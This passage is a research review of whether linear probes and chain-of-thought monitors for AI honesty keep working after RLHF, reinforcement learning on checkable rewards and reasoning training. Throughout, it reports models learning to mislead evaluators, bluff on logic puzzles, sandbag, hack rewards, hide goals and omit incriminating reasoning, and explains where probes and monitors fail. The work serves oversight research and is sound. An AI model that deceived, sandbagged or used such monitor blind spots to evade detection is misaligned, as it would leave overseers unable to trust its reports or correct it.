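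When the information was missing, Llama-3-8B told the user that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief, $p$. If $y$ is 1 when the model claims that a statement is true and 0 when it claims that it is false, their "Bullshit Index" is

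$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 1 means that the claims bear little relation to the beliefs. An index near 0 means that they are closely related, either because the model is sincere or because it consistently asserts the opposite of what it believes. RLHF increased the index by 0.285.

Liang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model still tracks the truth but has become less committed to reporting it. If they are right, a truth probe could be more useful after RLHF, because it would catch claims that contradict the model's beliefs. But their measure of belief also comes from the model's output. It could miss information that is in the activations but not in the output, as happened with the answers of Laubrock's base models. It could also change because RLHF affects how the model handles multiple-choice questions.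 Running a frozen probe on the same two checkpoints would avoid both problems.

Even a working truth probe might miss much of this deception. The most common false assurances came when the model had no information about the feature, so it may have had no belief for the claim to contradict. RLHF also made *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, more frequent and nearly doubled its estimated harm to users, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of how well their purchases turned out.

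*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is sometimes taken as evidence that RLHF defeats probes. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. After RLHF, the models' accuracy barely improved, but the share of wrong outputs approved by evaluators working under a time limit rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering setup and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

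Wen and colleagues then tried a probing method that Anthropic researchers had developed to detect "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears. The method builds a detector from the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the model is a helpful AI. The method had achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on a sleeper agent, but even an improved version did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

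This result does not show that RLHF made the probe stale. Wen and colleagues did not report the probe's accuracy on the same model before RLHF, so the probe may never have worked on that model. Also, the sleeper agent was trained to produce flawed code on purpose, whereas a model trained with RLHF may write a wrong program because it can't solve the problem. If the model doesn't represent the program as wrong, an honesty probe has no dishonesty to detect.

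The behavioral findings are also in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the RLHF setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They acknowledge in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that their evidence isn't comprehensive, so the other experiments may still be valid.

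## Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks make probes fail?

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make a frozen probe's decision threshold useless while leaving most of its ranking ability intact. This happened when a small model learned to bluff on logic puzzles. In other RLVR runs, the accuracy of frozen probes fell somewhat or barely changed. Most of these probes detect narrow properties, such as whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about general deception probes.

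### How RLVR updates a model

With GRPO, the usual RLVR algorithm in the experiments below, a training step works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get the answer's *advantage*.
4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

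For answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, the update pushes the weights in the direction that increases

$$\sum_i A_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x), \qquad A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j R_j .$$

Many versions also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation and limit how far one update can go.

As with SFT and preference training, the formula has no term for the activations, so it doesn't favor changes that keep a probe working.

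There are still reasons to expect small changes. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights. The model also learns from its own answers, which were already fairly likely, rather than from someone else's text. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites an argument by Shenfeld and colleagues that this kind of training causes less forgetting than SFT because the model's outputs stay closer to the original model's.

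But even a small change can matter if it falls along the probe's direction. This seems most likely when the reward favors one of the two answers that the probe separates, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment.

### A reward that pays for bluffing

A failed test proves that a program has a bug, but a program can pass every test and still have one. If training rewards a model for calling a program correct whenever no test fails, it will sometimes reward a false claim. Bottman and Oblomkov built a logic task with the same imbalance. They could generate as many new puzzles as they wanted, and they knew the answer to each.

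The task in each puzzle is to decide whether a goal follows from some facts and rules, which are written in a simple form of Datalog, a logic programming language. Suppose p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2 together, and p4 follows from p3. The goal p4 is then derivable. To make a twin puzzle whose goal is not derivable, the researchers change one rule so that p4 follows from p6 instead of p3, where p6 is neither a fact nor derivable. The real puzzles involve 20 statements like these.

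The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow from the facts. A program checks the proof or the list, and the reward is:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| DERIVABLE with a valid proof | 1 |
| DERIVABLE without a valid proof | $b = 0.6$ |
| UNDERIVABLE with a valid list | $r$, which varies between runs |
| UNDERIVABLE with an invalid list | 0 |

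An underivable puzzle has no valid proof, so answering DERIVABLE always earns a reward of $b = 0.6$. Bottman and Oblomkov call this answer a bluff. The honest answer earns $r$, but only if the list is valid, which has probability $p$. Honesty therefore earns more on average than bluffing when $pr/b$ is above 1. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on such puzzles, had a $p$ of 0.77.

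If $r = 0.737$, the ratio is 0.95. Suppose a group contains four bluffs and four honest answers, and three of the honest answers have valid lists. The average reward is 0.576, so each bluff has an advantage of 0.024. Each valid honest answer has an advantage of 0.161, but the invalid one has an advantage of −0.576. The honest answers therefore average −0.024, so the update makes bluffing slightly more likely.

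Before this training, the model answered honestly on 99% of underivable puzzles. That share fell to 2% or less within 40 steps in every run at a ratio of 0.80. Every run from this starting model at ratios of 1.07 and above ended with the model answering at least 87% of these puzzles honestly.

At ratios just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model got better at honest answers before it stopped giving them. In four runs at 0.95, practice raised the success rate of honest answers from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough for honesty to bring more reward than bluffing. Honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. As a control, the researchers replaced the checker with one that rewarded honest answers at random 77% of the time, whether or not their lists were valid. Getting better at the task no longer increased the reward, and all four runs at the same ratio ended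 in bluffing.

Derivable puzzles add to the pull toward bluffing, because DERIVABLE is the right answer to them and the model partly generalises from one kind of puzzle to the other. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that an update makes the model more honest when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa .$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate, weighted toward puzzles on which the model still gives both answers, and $\kappa$ is the relative strength of the pull from derivable puzzles. $\kappa$ started at about 2.7 and fell quickly as the model settled on DERIVABLE for those puzzles. This explains why honesty dipped early even in some runs where honesty earned more reward.

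The researchers estimated from the model's gradients that an update on a derivable puzzle moved the verdict on underivable puzzles about as much as an update on another underivable puzzle did. They compare this to shifting a single bias that all the puzzles share. If training shifts the model's activations in a similar way, a probe's scores might change but stay in mostly the same order.

### A frozen probe on the collapsed models

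Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. It read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its verdict. At layer 27, which they chose using only the starting model, the probe was 99% accurate. They then applied it unchanged to the trained models.

In ten collapsed models, the probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. But at its old threshold, the probe misclassified 55 to 98% of underivable puzzles as derivable, and the models now made the same mistake. A developer who relied on that threshold to catch bluffs would have missed most of them.

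A score above 0 meant "derivable". Underivable puzzles averaged between −9 and −18 in the runs that ended honest. In the collapsed models they averaged between +2 and +13, while derivable puzzles averaged between +22 and +27. Most underivable puzzles in the collapsed models scored above 0, but they still tended to score below the derivable ones.

The probe remained 91 to 99.6% accurate at its old threshold in the runs that ended honest, including one where honesty had fallen to 6% before recovering. These five runs cover the range of outcomes:

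| $pr/b$ and reward | Honest answers at the end | Refit accuracy | Frozen accuracy, old threshold | Frozen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, checker | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| 0.95, lottery | 1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 0.987 |
| 0.93, checker | 35% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 0.999 |
| 0.95, checker | 68% | 97.9% | 91.2% | 0.998 |
| 3.00, checker | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |

A new threshold would repair much of the damage in the collapsed models but probably not all of it. If the two classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, the best threshold would give 84% accuracy at an AUROC of 0.916 and 94% at an AUROC of 0.987. Refit probes reached 97.5 to 98.8% on the same ten models, so the direction had probably rotated a little as well.

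The choice of layer also mattered. At layer 25, the frozen probe's AUROC was at least 0.99 in all ten models. But the researchers could identify this layer only after training, and they had no reason to prefer it based on the starting model.

On harder puzzles, whose proofs have three levels instead of two, the probe was only about 90% accurate before reinforcement learning. Its AUROC was 0.895 to 0.953 in the six collapsed models and about 0.97 in the models that stayed honest. Refit probes were still 88 to 90% accurate, so here too the collapse had removed very little of the information.

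Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth but have stopped reporting it. The puzzles are better evidence for this than a game that states the answer in the prompt, because the model has to work out whether the goal follows. The twins also have the same facts, the same number of rules and the same length, which removes some obvious shortcuts.

It is less clear that the probe detects a belief separate from the model's tendency to give a particular answer. The starting model was right on nearly every puzzle, so the correct verdict was almost always the one it was about to give, as with Jayabahu's ally-fit probes. The probe can't have been detecting only the final verdict in the collapsed models, since that was nearly always DERIVABLE. But a model can give the same verdict every time while leaning toward it more strongly on derivable puzzles, and the probe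 might have picked up that difference.

Comparing the probe with the probabilities behind the model's answers would help here. Ravulapalli and Chadha made this kind of comparison with Pythia-1.4B, on prompts that pair entities with tasks. One classifier used the final activations, and another used the scores the model gave to the candidate answers. On 193 questions the model got wrong, the two classifiers performed about equally well. Both were weak, with accuracies of 14% and 18% among 25 candidates, so the test could have missed a real difference. Still, the result fits their earlier counterexample, in which the answer scores contained everything the probe could read.

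Even if the same is true of the Datalog probe, it could catch bluffs once a developer had reset its threshold. It is unclear whether the probe would still work if training made the model equally confident in DERIVABLE on every puzzle.

### Rewards for code and arithmetic

The Datalog reward acted directly on the distinction that the probe read. Ravulapalli and Chadha studied a case where the reward had no such connection to the probe. Their probe reads which task a prompt has assigned to which entity, and they tracked it while GRPO trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3 to write code.

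The frozen probe's accuracy fell by 0.150, and the refit probes' accuracy fell by about half as much, even though the reward never tested the property the probes measure.

The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps with ten pairs in the prompt. This might suggest that the underlying information had weakened, but the refit probes in that set of measurements showed no clear trend, unlike the refit probes compared with the frozen probe. The disagreement is hard to resolve because Ravulapalli and Chadha haven't publicly released all the data behind these results.

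RLVR had much less effect as the last stage of post-training. In OLMo-2-7B, probe accuracy on the same kind of task rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR. The model's errors on 400 questions fell from 194 to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The correlation between the probe's and the model's rankings of the candidate answers also rose, from 0.367 in the base model to 0.667. A developer who looked only at the base and final models might credit RLVR with a change that SFT had already made.

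Most of this signal forms even earlier, during pretraining. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested pretraining checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, probe accuracy rose to between 0.65 and 0.71, compared with 0.167 for guessing among the tasks in the prompt. In the two models with fewer than 500 million parameters, it stayed close to that baseline. Their summary results for OLMo-2 show a similar rise at 1 and 13 billion parameters but no clear trend at 7 billion, where they had only six checkpoints.

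The probes also improved more than the models' answers did. In a second analysis of Pythia-1.4B, using a separately written program, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's accuracy reached only 0.610. So by the end of pretraining, this model contained more information than its answers showed. RLVR could improve such answers without creating a new representation.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for this pattern in arithmetic, using 13 checkpoints saved every 200 steps during the RLVR stage of OLMo-2-1B. The model's first-attempt accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. But early in training it solved 94.5% of the problems when given 256 attempts, so it could already find most of the solutions before training made them more likely.

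The researchers then inserted an error into an early step of a correct solution, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and let the model continue. They fitted a new probe at each checkpoint to distinguish altered solutions from correct ones. Each probe read the activation at a number in a later step that depended on the altered one. The AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range about as wide as the uncertainty in a single measurement. Results for two other kinds of error, swapping an operator and rescaling a result, varied even less.

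A flat line could also mean that the method was too crude to detect change. To check, Bangera and Gupta trained classifiers on activations from correct solutions to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, so training had clearly changed the activations there, but they performed near chance at the intermediate steps.

They expect an error probe from one checkpoint to work on the others, but they didn't test a frozen probe. The checkpoint classifiers support this for the intermediate steps. If a linear classifier can't distinguish early activations from late ones, the average activation can't have moved far relative to the spread, so an old threshold should still be roughly right. In the experiment described earlier, by contrast, classifiers could tell two similar LoRA fine-tunes apart almost perfectly. But the first checkpoint came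 after 200 steps of RLVR, so the checkpoint classifiers would miss any earlier change.

### How far the activations move

RLVR can also change activations a great deal without removing the information a refit probe uses. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO on grade-school maths. The probes separated maths problems from factual questions, which Nabi describes as reasoning versus factual recall. This distinction does not directly concern honesty.

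New probes separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 1.00 both before and after GRPO. But the direction between the group averages changed, with a mean cosine of 0.453 between the old and new directions across the 28 layers. The old and new probe weights had a mean cosine of 0.445. The activations for individual prompts also changed, with an average cosine between old and new of 0.99 in the first layer and 0.49 in the last.

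Nabi doesn't report how well the old probe worked on the new model and, as explained earlier, the angle alone can't settle it.

The apparent rotation may also be partly due to how easy the task is. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts had an AUROC of 0.991, so many different directions probably separate the groups well. Even in the untrained model, the fitted probe and the difference between the averages were least similar around layer 15, with a cosine of about 0.73, which is also where the directions before and after GRPO differed most. However, the activations themselves changed a lot in the later layers, and that measurement doesn't depend on any probe.

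In other models, reinforcement learning barely changed the activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran a preliminary test on models from the SimpleRL-Zoo collection, including versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models. The AUROC of a frozen probe for harmful requests changed by at most 0.002.

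The activations had moved by only 0.6 to 1.8% of their length, compared with about 20% in the last layer of the 4-bit Llama-3-8B-Instruct described earlier. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study, warning that testing a probe on a model that has barely changed can't show whether the probe would still work after a larger change. The models do show that RLVR doesn't always change activations much.

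This makes Nabi's result harder to generalise. Nabi didn't train the GRPO checkpoint and can't tell whether its reward, learning rate or length of training caused the rotation. Without intermediate checkpoints, Nabi also can't tell whether the direction rotated gradually or early in training.

### Why the results differ

In Datalog, the frozen probe's old threshold failed only when the reward taught the model to give the same answer to both kinds of puzzle. The amount of training doesn't explain the failures. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same starting model for 100 steps with different values of $r$, and the probe's accuracy at its old threshold ranged from 50.8% at the lowest ratio to 99.2% at the highest. With a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, accuracy was 99.6%.

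This is worrying for honesty monitoring because a probe's scores may shift most when training teaches a model to bluff, which is when a developer most needs the threshold to work. A developer with labelled examples can set a new threshold, but using the model's own answers as labels would train the monitor to treat bluffs as honest.

Some of the more reassuring results come from refit probes. Bangera and Gupta fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, and Nabi fitted one before and one after GRPO, so neither result shows that an old probe would have kept working. Other researchers ran frozen probes on models that had clearly changed. Those probes lost accuracy on models trained with the coding reward and on the collapsed Datalog models, but not on the Datalog models that stayed honest.

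These losses aren't directly comparable. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe picks the highest-scoring task from a list, so it has no single threshold to reset, and its lower accuracy means it ranked the right task first less often. The Datalog probe lost a similar amount of accuracy or more at its old threshold, but its ranking declined much less. A developer who saw only the two accuracy figures might choose the same repair for both, but a new threshold would help only the Datalog probe.

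The position a probe reads probably matters too. Bangera and Gupta found clear changes at the final answer and almost none in the steps before it. The Datalog probe read the last token before the verdict, where the reward should have a strong effect. Laubrock similarly found that, for post-training in general, probes transferred worst at the last token of the prompt. The change may appear at different tokens when a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

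A narrow probe also has an easier task than a general one. The researchers tested the Datalog probe on the same kind of puzzle it was trained on, whereas a deception probe usually has to recognise a new kind of lie. Jayabahu cites a below-chance average for deception probes after RLVR that never used them, but those probes were tested outside their training domain, where deception probes often do poorly even without further training of the model.

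Evidence from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grader, also favors specific probes. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, measured activations from two small models along directions for three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the shortcut score showed no trend. When the models learned to hack the reward, the shortcut score rose with the rate of hacking, and hacked answers scored higher than both right and wrong answers that didn't involve hacking. The deception and evaluation-awareness scores followed hacking less consistently. A change in a probe's average score doesn't necessarily mean the probe is stale, because the behavior itself may have become more common.

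Model size doesn't explain these differences in any obvious way. The activations changed a lot in Nabi's 0.6-billion-parameter model, but not at the intermediate steps in Bangera and Gupta's 1-billion-parameter model. Training with the coding reward made a frozen probe perform worse at 7 billion parameters, while the SimpleRL-Zoo models showed almost no change at up to 32 billion. Each study used a different reward and probed a different property, so these results can't isolate the effect of size. Testing it would require training models of several sizes with the same reward and running the same frozen probe on each. The training would also have to change the models' behavior enough that the probe could fail.

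## Does training a model to reason step by step change what a probe reads?

Training a model to reason step by step changes which tokens a probe should read. A model that answers immediately has often settled on its answer by the last token of the prompt, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before settling on one. Probes can work well on reasoning models if they read suitable tokens. It is still unclear whether an honesty probe fitted before reasoning training works afterwards, because the closest test used a probe that detects harmful requests.

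Developers teach reasoning through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers or through SFT on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. Either way, the model learns to write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer, and users may see only the answer.

### Which tokens to read

Suppose a shop tells its AI assistant that a heater has a dangerous fault, and a customer asks whether the heater is safe. The assistant sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, but it always considers both options first. These are invented scores from a deception probe that flags anything above 1:

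| Tokens the probe reads | Response that ends in a lie | Response that ends in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning about the fault | −1 (300 tokens) | −1 (200 tokens) |
| Reasoning that drafts a lie | 3 (100 tokens) | 3 (200 tokens) |
| Answer | 2.5 (20 tokens) | −2 (20 tokens) |
| Average over reasoning and answer | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Two responses to the same prompt have the same probe score at the prompt's last token, because the model computes that activation before it writes anything. If the model lies in 40% of its responses to the prompt, a probe at that token can at best estimate that rate and can't identify which responses are lies.

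A high score midway through the reasoning may only mean that the model is drafting a lie it will later reject. Averaging over the whole response doesn't solve this, because the answer makes up just 20 of the 420 tokens and barely affects the average. The honest response still gets the higher average. Taking the highest score fails too, since both responses reach 3. Only the scores on the answer tokens correctly distinguish the honest response from the dishonest one.

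Cooney and colleagues excluded the reasoning when they probed their reasoning models. Their version of the instruction-pair probe averages over the rest of the assistant's tokens, and their "did you lie?" probe reads only the yes-or-no reply.

A probe that reads the answer runs too late to interrupt an agent while it is still planning. Laubrock also found that probes transferred worst at the token where a model forms its answer, so an old probe may be most likely to lose accuracy at the position with the clearest signal.

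### Probes for correct answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a probe can tell when a model's intermediate answer is correct. They studied QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning from its R1 model. They split each chain of thought wherever the model changed course, using cues such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each chunk contained one intermediate answer. The probe used the last layer's activations at the last token of each chunk. It was a small neural network, but in many cases a linear probe worked as well.

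On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes' AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.84 on two sets of maths problems, 0.80 on harder competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The largest Qwen model scored above 0.9 on the competition problems, but that test had only 104 working answers from 25 problems. A probe trained on one of the easier maths sets worked about as well on the other, but a probe trained on the logic puzzles lost 0.10 AUROC on one of those maths sets.

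The signal was weaker before the model had stated its answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% at the halfway point and 79% at the end. About 77% of the working answers in that dataset were correct, so always guessing "correct" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC is therefore a better measure than accuracy.

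This probe probably tracks something closer to the model's confidence. It doesn't measure honesty, because a wrong answer may be a sincere mistake. Zhang and colleagues used it to stop the model once the probe gave an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being correct. That cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

They also fitted a probe to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, and that probe performed much worse. They suggest that reasoning training may improve a model's ability to check its own answers. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the reasoning model came from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, not the Instruct version. Each probe also read text written by its own model. The reasoning model may have checked its answer several times in writing, and a probe at the end could pick up the result of those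 checks even if training hadn't changed how the model represents correctness.

### Probes for the answer a model is about to give

A probe that reads a single token can fail when the relevant information is spread across the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B would eventually choose, using only the reasoning up to a given point. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance at every layer and position.

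Attention probes did much better. An attention probe learns which tokens to read as well as how to read them. In a simple version, it gives the activation $h_t$ at each token a weight $a_t$ and scores the weighted average:

$$s = w \cdot \sum_t a_t h_t + b, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot h_u}},$$

where $q$ is a learned vector. Tokens that match $q$ count heavily and the rest hardly count at all. In the heater example, such a probe could learn to ignore drafts and concentrate on the tokens where the model decides. These probes could predict the final answer from the second half of R1's layers and from the last three-quarters of GPT-OSS's.

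The failure of single-token probes is consistent with Zhang's results, because Zhang and colleagues probed tokens where the model had just given an answer, while Boppana and colleagues also needed predictions at arbitrary points in the reasoning.

On questions that mostly required recall, the attention probes could predict the answer long before the text showed it. In 215 of 522 R1 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. For one history question, R1 wrote that it needed to recall a term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. On harder science questions, the probe's accuracy rose about as fast as that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read R1's reasoning and guessed what answer R1 would reach.

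The probe's target was the model's eventual choice, right or wrong, so it detects which answer the model has committed to, not whether that answer is true. The gap on easy questions may not involve concealment either. Gemini could decline to guess when the text didn't point to an answer, and a model that checks every option before answering will produce a lot of text like that. The result still matters for honesty monitoring, because if a model can settle on an answer before its reasoning reveals it, it may do the same with a false claim.

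### Probes for deception

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, looked for deception in QwQ-32B at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. One prompt warned the model that telling the truth would lead to its deletion, and another contained no threat. At each of the model's 64 layers, they used the main direction of difference between its activations on the two prompts as a classifier. It was 89% accurate, with the most consistent results at layers 39 to 50. They don't report AUROC.

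The tests used the threatening prompt and a prompt that left the model free to lie or not. The model never lied in response to the second prompt, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the threat. As in the heater example, such a classifier couldn't distinguish two different responses to the same prompt.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that used such a shortcut to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart without error. It relied entirely on differences in the tasks' format.

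Cooney's models that were trained to hide a behavior or belief are a harder test, and all of them are reasoning models. The instruction-pair probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these models, and the "did you lie?" probe's fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Both probes were refit, so staleness doesn't explain the drops.

Better probes recovered much of that loss. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model had stated something it knew to be false. They retested Cooney's seven kinds of trained model and added one of their own. At the end of each response they appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", ran the probe once with the reply "Yes." and once with "No.", and used the difference:

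$$s = s_{\text{Yes}} - s_{\text{No}}.$$

Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic, cancels out. The researchers also removed the model's reasoning from the transcript so the probe couldn't rely on that text.

Their most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperformed at maths. The researchers argue that the maths model, when asked, may not believe it has a hidden goal. When they added an example of its underperformance to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

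The probe's advantage over simply asking the model is less clear. The probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, against 0.913 for comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie. The follow-up question may explain much of the probe's accuracy. Hollinsworth and colleagues also fitted a separate probe for each model, so the experiment provides little evidence about reusing an old one. Only 5.5% of their training transcripts contained any reasoning.

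### The missing comparison

Tsatsos applied frozen probes to models before and after reasoning training. The probes were fitted to four base models to detect harmful requests, and their AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. But they read the last eight tokens of the prompt, before the reasoning begins. The harmfulness of a request also doesn't depend on what the model writes next, whereas a model may not arrive at a lie until it has reasoned.

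To test an honesty probe properly, a researcher could take a base model and the reasoning model trained from it and have both answer the same questions. The researcher would then run both sets of responses through both models and use a frozen probe and a refit probe to score each of the four combinations of model and responses at the end of the prompt, at the end of each reasoning step and in the answer.

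If the frozen probe fails when the reasoning model processes the base model's short answers, the change in weights is responsible, because the text is the same. If it fails on the long reasoning even when the base model processes it, the probe never worked on that kind of text. Zhang and colleagues changed the weights and the text together, so their comparison can't separate the two effects. Tsatsos kept the text the same, but it contained no reasoning. The test should include many responses in which the model considers a lie and then rejects it, because a probe that averages over tokens is most likely to fail on these.

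### Does training make written reasoning less informative?

The reasoning is a second source of evidence about what a model believes, and a person or another language model can read it without access to the activations. It often contains information that the answer leaves out. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave reasoning models questions with hints that could influence their answers. Keyword matching detected an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

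*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) calls the reasoning a second channel of generated text, and a model can leave things out of it too, so it isn't a transcript of the model's computation. Monitoring doesn't require one. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers define *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behavior from evidence such as its reasoning. For example, a model that skips an obvious step of arithmetic can still be easy to monitor.

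OpenAI's measurements during ordinary reinforcement learning don't clearly show a decline. In one frontier training run, monitorability seemed to drop late in training on a test for sandbagging, but Guan and colleagues traced the drop to noise. The test runs each problem 30 times with a prompt that encourages sandbagging and 30 times without it, then keeps the problems where the prompt seems to increase the behavior. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 30% of the time under both prompts. The standard deviation of the measured difference is then

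$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.12,$$

so many problems will show an increase of 10 points or more by chance. A monitor would find no sign of sandbagging in the reasoning, because there was none, and the test would count that as a failure.

The researchers fixed this by using some of the samples to select problems and the rest to measure monitorability. This correction removes the evidence for a drop, but from about step 600 onwards, too few problems passed the selection to give a reliable score.

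Small experiments give more reason for concern. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy environments where the reward penalised models for mentioning something, such as a form of cheating, in their final output. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, even though the reward never applied there and even when it was relevant to the task. In *Do models say what they learn?*, a 7-billion-parameter chat model learned through reinforcement learning to approve loans according to attributes such as nationality, but rarely gave those attributes as reasons. Neither result establishes how quickly such omissions develop in a large training run, but both show that leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully prevent them.

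### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

Rewarding or penalising the reasoning directly is riskier, because a model can get more reward by leaving out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI has a policy against this but disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

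Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI gave Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, an early draft of its findings. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis. Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the rewards graders gave, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the model's score.

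These checks could still miss a rare but important change. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned a misaligned goal in one in a thousand of those responses and received a lower reward each time. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its reasoning stayed informative about everything else, so the monitorability score wouldn't change. Redwood considers this unlikely, but OpenAI's published evidence doesn't rule it out. Redwood also points out that later models can pick up uninformative reasoning if developers fine-tune them on the outputs of earlier ones.

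OpenAI also reports how well its models can shape or hide their reasoning. Korbak, Carroll and Baker think this ability is currently unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring. They caution that even if a model has little control over its reasoning, training directly on the reasoning could still make it less informative.

Some of the damage may be reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that strengthens the statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less informative, and the added stage restored most or all of the monitorability they had lost.

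### Do probes and written reasoning fail on the same cases?

Using both sources helps most when they miss different lies. Suppose a probe misses a share $m_p$ of lies and a monitor that reads the reasoning misses a share $m_r$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m_p m_r + \rho \sqrt{m_p(1-m_p)\,m_r(1-m_r)}.$$

If each misses 20% of lies, together they miss 4% when their failures are independent, 12% when the correlation between their failures is 0.5, and 20% when they miss exactly the same lies.

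Existing tests of deception can't establish this correlation. On Cooney's trained models, a judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above either probe, partly because the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They did this to make sure the model held that belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly kept only the lies that a reasoning monitor had flagged. Both tests therefore left out most of the cases where the reasoning would mislead a monitor and a probe might be the only way to detect the deception.

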